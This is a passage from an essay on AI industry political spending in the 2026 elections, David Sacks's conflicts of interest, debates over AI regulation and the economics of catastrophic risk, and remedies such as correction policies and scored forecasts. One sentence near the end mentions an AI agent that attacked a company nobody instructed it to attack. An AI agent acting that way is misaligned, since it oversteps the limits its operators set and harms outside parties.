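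Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, had also given money to the network that was attacking Bores for working at Palantir. Vlasto pointed out that the money went to its Republican side.

Bores could have sued, but as a candidate he would have had to prove that Think Big knew the claim was false or had serious doubts about it, and the primary would have been long over before a court could rule. His campaign did write to the television stations, which are free to refuse an advertisement from a super PAC and can be liable for what it says. The campaign complained that Think Big had placed the advertisement late on a Friday so that stations could not pull it over the weekend.

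He lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had removed the opponent it targeted but had not gained an ally.

#### What voters were judging

Bores's supporters could at least argue that AI was an issue in his race. But Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns by the networks on both sides and found that they often left out AI, so those advertisements gave voters no chance to consider it. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also supported a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about Trump.

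The November results were bad for Leading the Future. Among competitive races, it spent the most on South Carolina's Senate election, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her by Sataua's count, though other trackers give lower figures. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. Republicans backed by the network also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina.

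Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, is slightly too harsh in saying that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered. Sataua counts Florida's 25th district as competitive, and Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat Think Big supported, won it by five points, although Public First's Republican arm had spent more than three times as much on his opponent.

The Florida result suggests that party mattered more than AI money. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that night. Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, and Leading the Future's candidates followed nearly the same pattern. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters can oppose a data centre near their home, or its effect on their electricity bills, without judging whether Andreessen was right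 about machines having goals.

Win rates can also mislead when they include safe races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, reached a success rate of 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were in doubt. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money in safe seats, so a similar figure from its spokesmen would be weak evidence of its influence.

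The donors were not on any ballot. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent and promised to return in 2028. At the typical 2% fee, the $15 billion that a16z raised in January 2026 brings in $300 million a year, so the $50 million its founders personally gave equals about two months of those fees. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If donors come to agree with him, they will spend less, but that would be a consequence of the spending's unpopularity rather than of any inaccurate claims.

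Elections don't measure the accuracy of the bill's supporters either. CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reports that in November the city's voters chose Wiener for Pelosi's seat in Congress over a candidate she had endorsed. Pelosi had opposed SB 1047. Wiener's victory can't settle who was right about the bill, and he won despite his mistaken account of when the Attorney General could sue under it.

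### David Sacks and the White House

Government officials can question a lobbyist, refuse a meeting or ignore a firm that has misled them. But for most of 2025 and 2026, one of the most senior officials responsible for AI policy was himself a venture capitalist. David Sacks, who co-founded Craft Ventures, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

He took the post as a special government employee, a category for outside experts who serve no more than 130 days a year. He did not have to sell his investments or publish a list of them, but Fortune (2024) noted that he would have to stand aside from matters affecting his interests unless he had a waiver. He received one in March 2025. The Lever quotes it as covering matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", meaning rules for the whole cryptocurrency industry rather than a dispute involving one company.

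By then, *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reports, Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. He also sold shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but The Public's Radio reports that he and the firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, said he had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis.

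In Sacks's defence, the waivers were public, so anyone could learn of the conflict and criticise it. Most of the people who understand startups and could advise a government also own stakes in them. But a waiver removes the legal penalty for acting on a conflict, and the conflict remains. Senator Warren's office (2025) wrote to ask how many days he had served and raised his holdings in AI and cryptocurrency, but her party was in the minority and could not compel an answer.

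Sacks left the post in March 2026. Reuters reported that his time as a special employee had ended and that he would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Its other members include Andreessen, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to The Daily Signal. The council makes recommendations and has no power to regulate, but it gives Sacks and Andreessen, both investors with large interests in AI, a regular way to reach the President.

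#### "Regulatory capture"

Sacks used his standing to dismiss the next round of warnings. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that in September 2026 he called the alarm about AI a political ploy and suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated". Even if somebody did plan the timing of the resignation, the danger could still be real.

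Sacks gave a better answer to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. On 30 November Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside AI laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a laboratory could use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government power to block training or release. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

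This adds an economic argument worth answering to Andreessen's story of the Bootleggers. Suppose audits and resident evaluators cost $30 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a laboratory that takes in $30 billion, but half of revenue for a startup that takes in $60 million. If the law covered both, Sacks would be right about its effect on competition.

Whether it would cover both depends on the threshold. SB 53 avoids most of the problem by concentrating on the largest companies, and a federal law could do the same. VandeHei and Allen reply instead that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that people can download and alter. That reply strengthens Sacks's objection, because a law that covered those models would impose its costs on the companies he is talking about. Supporters of the plan must either exempt small developers and accept the remaining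 risk, or cover them and accept some harm to competition.

Sacks passes the response test here because he gave a reason that others can examine. He has an interest in startups, and Amodei has one in a laboratory that could afford the rules. Both interests are relevant, but neither settles the point. The column introduces Sacks by his public office and does not mention his investments. It also notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, in September, the government had passed no new law, and the laboratories had only signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves.

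Congress may soon be a more demanding forum, because Democrats will control the House from January 2027 and its committees can call witnesses and demand documents. Those committees could press investors for answers in a way no interviewer has been able to, though a hostile committee can be as one-sided as a friendly podcast.

### Do markets hold investors to account?

Andreessen would answer that markets punish people who are wrong, and in many cases they do. If he backs a company whose product nobody wants, his fund loses money and its investors may go elsewhere next time. But markets work much less well when there is a small chance of very large harm to people outside the deal.

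Suppose a fund earns $200 million from an AI company. The manifesto puts innovators' share of the value they create at about 2%, so society would gain $10 billion in all. If the technology also carried a 1% chance of a disaster costing outsiders $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $10 billion, which cancels the whole gain.

| Chance of the disaster | Average loss to outsiders | Society's net gain | Fund's profit if no disaster happens |
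|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $10 billion | $200 million |
| 0.01% | $100 million | $9.9 billion | $200 million |
| 1% | $10 billion | $0 | $200 million |
| 5% | $50 billion | −$40 billion | $200 million |

The last column is the same in every row, so an observer cannot tell from the fund's returns whether a technology is harmless or does society $40 billion of damage on average. The fund also has little reason to find out. If it had invested $100 million in the company, a 1% chance of losing all of it would cost the fund $1 million on average, compared with $10 billion for everyone else.

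A long run of successful funds would be weaker evidence of safety than one might expect. If 50 separate funds each carried a 1% risk of disaster, there would be about a 61% chance (0.99^50) that none of them ended in one. After 50 funds without a disaster, a reader who initially thought a 1% risk and no risk were equally likely should still see about a 38% chance that the risk was 1%.

The same calculation can also favor the optimist. At a chance of one in 10,000, society comes out $9.9 billion ahead, and an official who blocked the technology out of caution would cost society almost all of that. Andreessen therefore needed to argue only that a catastrophe was unlikely enough, not that it was impossible, and evidence can bear on a claim about probability. How unlikely it must be depends on how bad the disaster is. If it killed all eight billion people, and each life were valued at just $1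 million, the loss would be $8 quadrillion, and a chance of one in 800,000 would be enough to cancel the gain.

Legal liability is one way to make prices reflect some of this information. Suppose the law required AI companies to insure themselves for $10 billion of harm to others. An insurer who believed there was a 1% risk of that harm would charge at least $100 million, and one who believed there was no risk would charge very little, so the premium would reflect the insurer's estimate of the risk, which profits do not. Insurers might guess badly, since nobody has good data on such events, and startups would struggle to afford the cover. But in 2024 Midha proposed "zero liability" for the people who build models. That should worry anyone who wants markets to discipline AI developers, because it removes one of the few ways developers could be made to pay for the harm.

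### Remedies, and the risk of chilling speech

A legal penalty for false statements about AI would probably do more harm than good. In 2026, an administration whose best-known AI adviser called alarm about AI a ploy would have decided what was false, and the first people it penalised might well have been researchers who predict disasters that have not happened. Wider liability would also favour people who can pay lawyers. Critics such as Jacobs and Lovely, who made accusations of lying that they did not prove, would have had more to fear from a lawsuit than the billionaire.

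People might also respond by making fewer claims that anyone can check. A writer who faces a fine for a wrong figure can leave the figure out, and "AI will save the world" is much harder to refute than a statement about what a bill requires. Any remedy should make it easier to be specific and to admit mistakes.

For very little money, a firm could publish a correction policy that says where readers can report an error, how quickly it will review the report, and where the correction will appear. a16z could have used one to correct the Stanford link, or Midha's claim about proving that models are safe. Some firms will worry that admitting an error invites ridicule or a lawsuit, but newspapers publish corrections despite these risks. Publishing corrections also gives readers a reason to trust the claims a firm hasn't corrected.

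Legislatures could do something similar without affecting public debate. A committee could ask everyone who submits written evidence to report any errors they later discover, and publish the notice beside the original. Casado's statement to the Senate would then appear with his own admission that it was wrong. This would burden only people who chose to address lawmakers, and it would apply equally to a bill's sponsors and opponents.

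Dated forecasts would make predictions easier to check. Midha said that most startups would "have to relocate", without giving a date or a number. He could have said that he was 80% confident that at least a quarter of California's AI startups would leave within two years of the bill taking effect. A common way to grade such a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. He would have scored 0.04 (0.2 squared) if at least a quarter had left, and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if fewer had. A single score proves little, but 30 would show whether his confidence was justified.

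The method fails for extinction itself, because a person who says 1% looks fine every year that nothing happens. Forecasters can bet on earlier steps, such as whether an AI agent will again attack a company that nobody told it to attack, and how much damage it will do. Andreessen told Thompson in 2023 what kind of behaviour would alarm him. His answer would have been a useful forecast if it had included a date and a clearer description.

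Debates are the most entertaining remedy and the easiest to do badly. Pinker's complaint about them is fair, since live debate rewards quickness and a good line. A better model is what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree beforehand on a test and on what each would conclude from each result. Andreessen and Patel, for example, could agree on what evidence would show that developers understand a model well enough to control it, then ask a third party to look for it. Participation should be voluntary. Investors who turn down a serious offer lose only some of their readers' confidence, and people who warn about AI should expect the same if they refuse.
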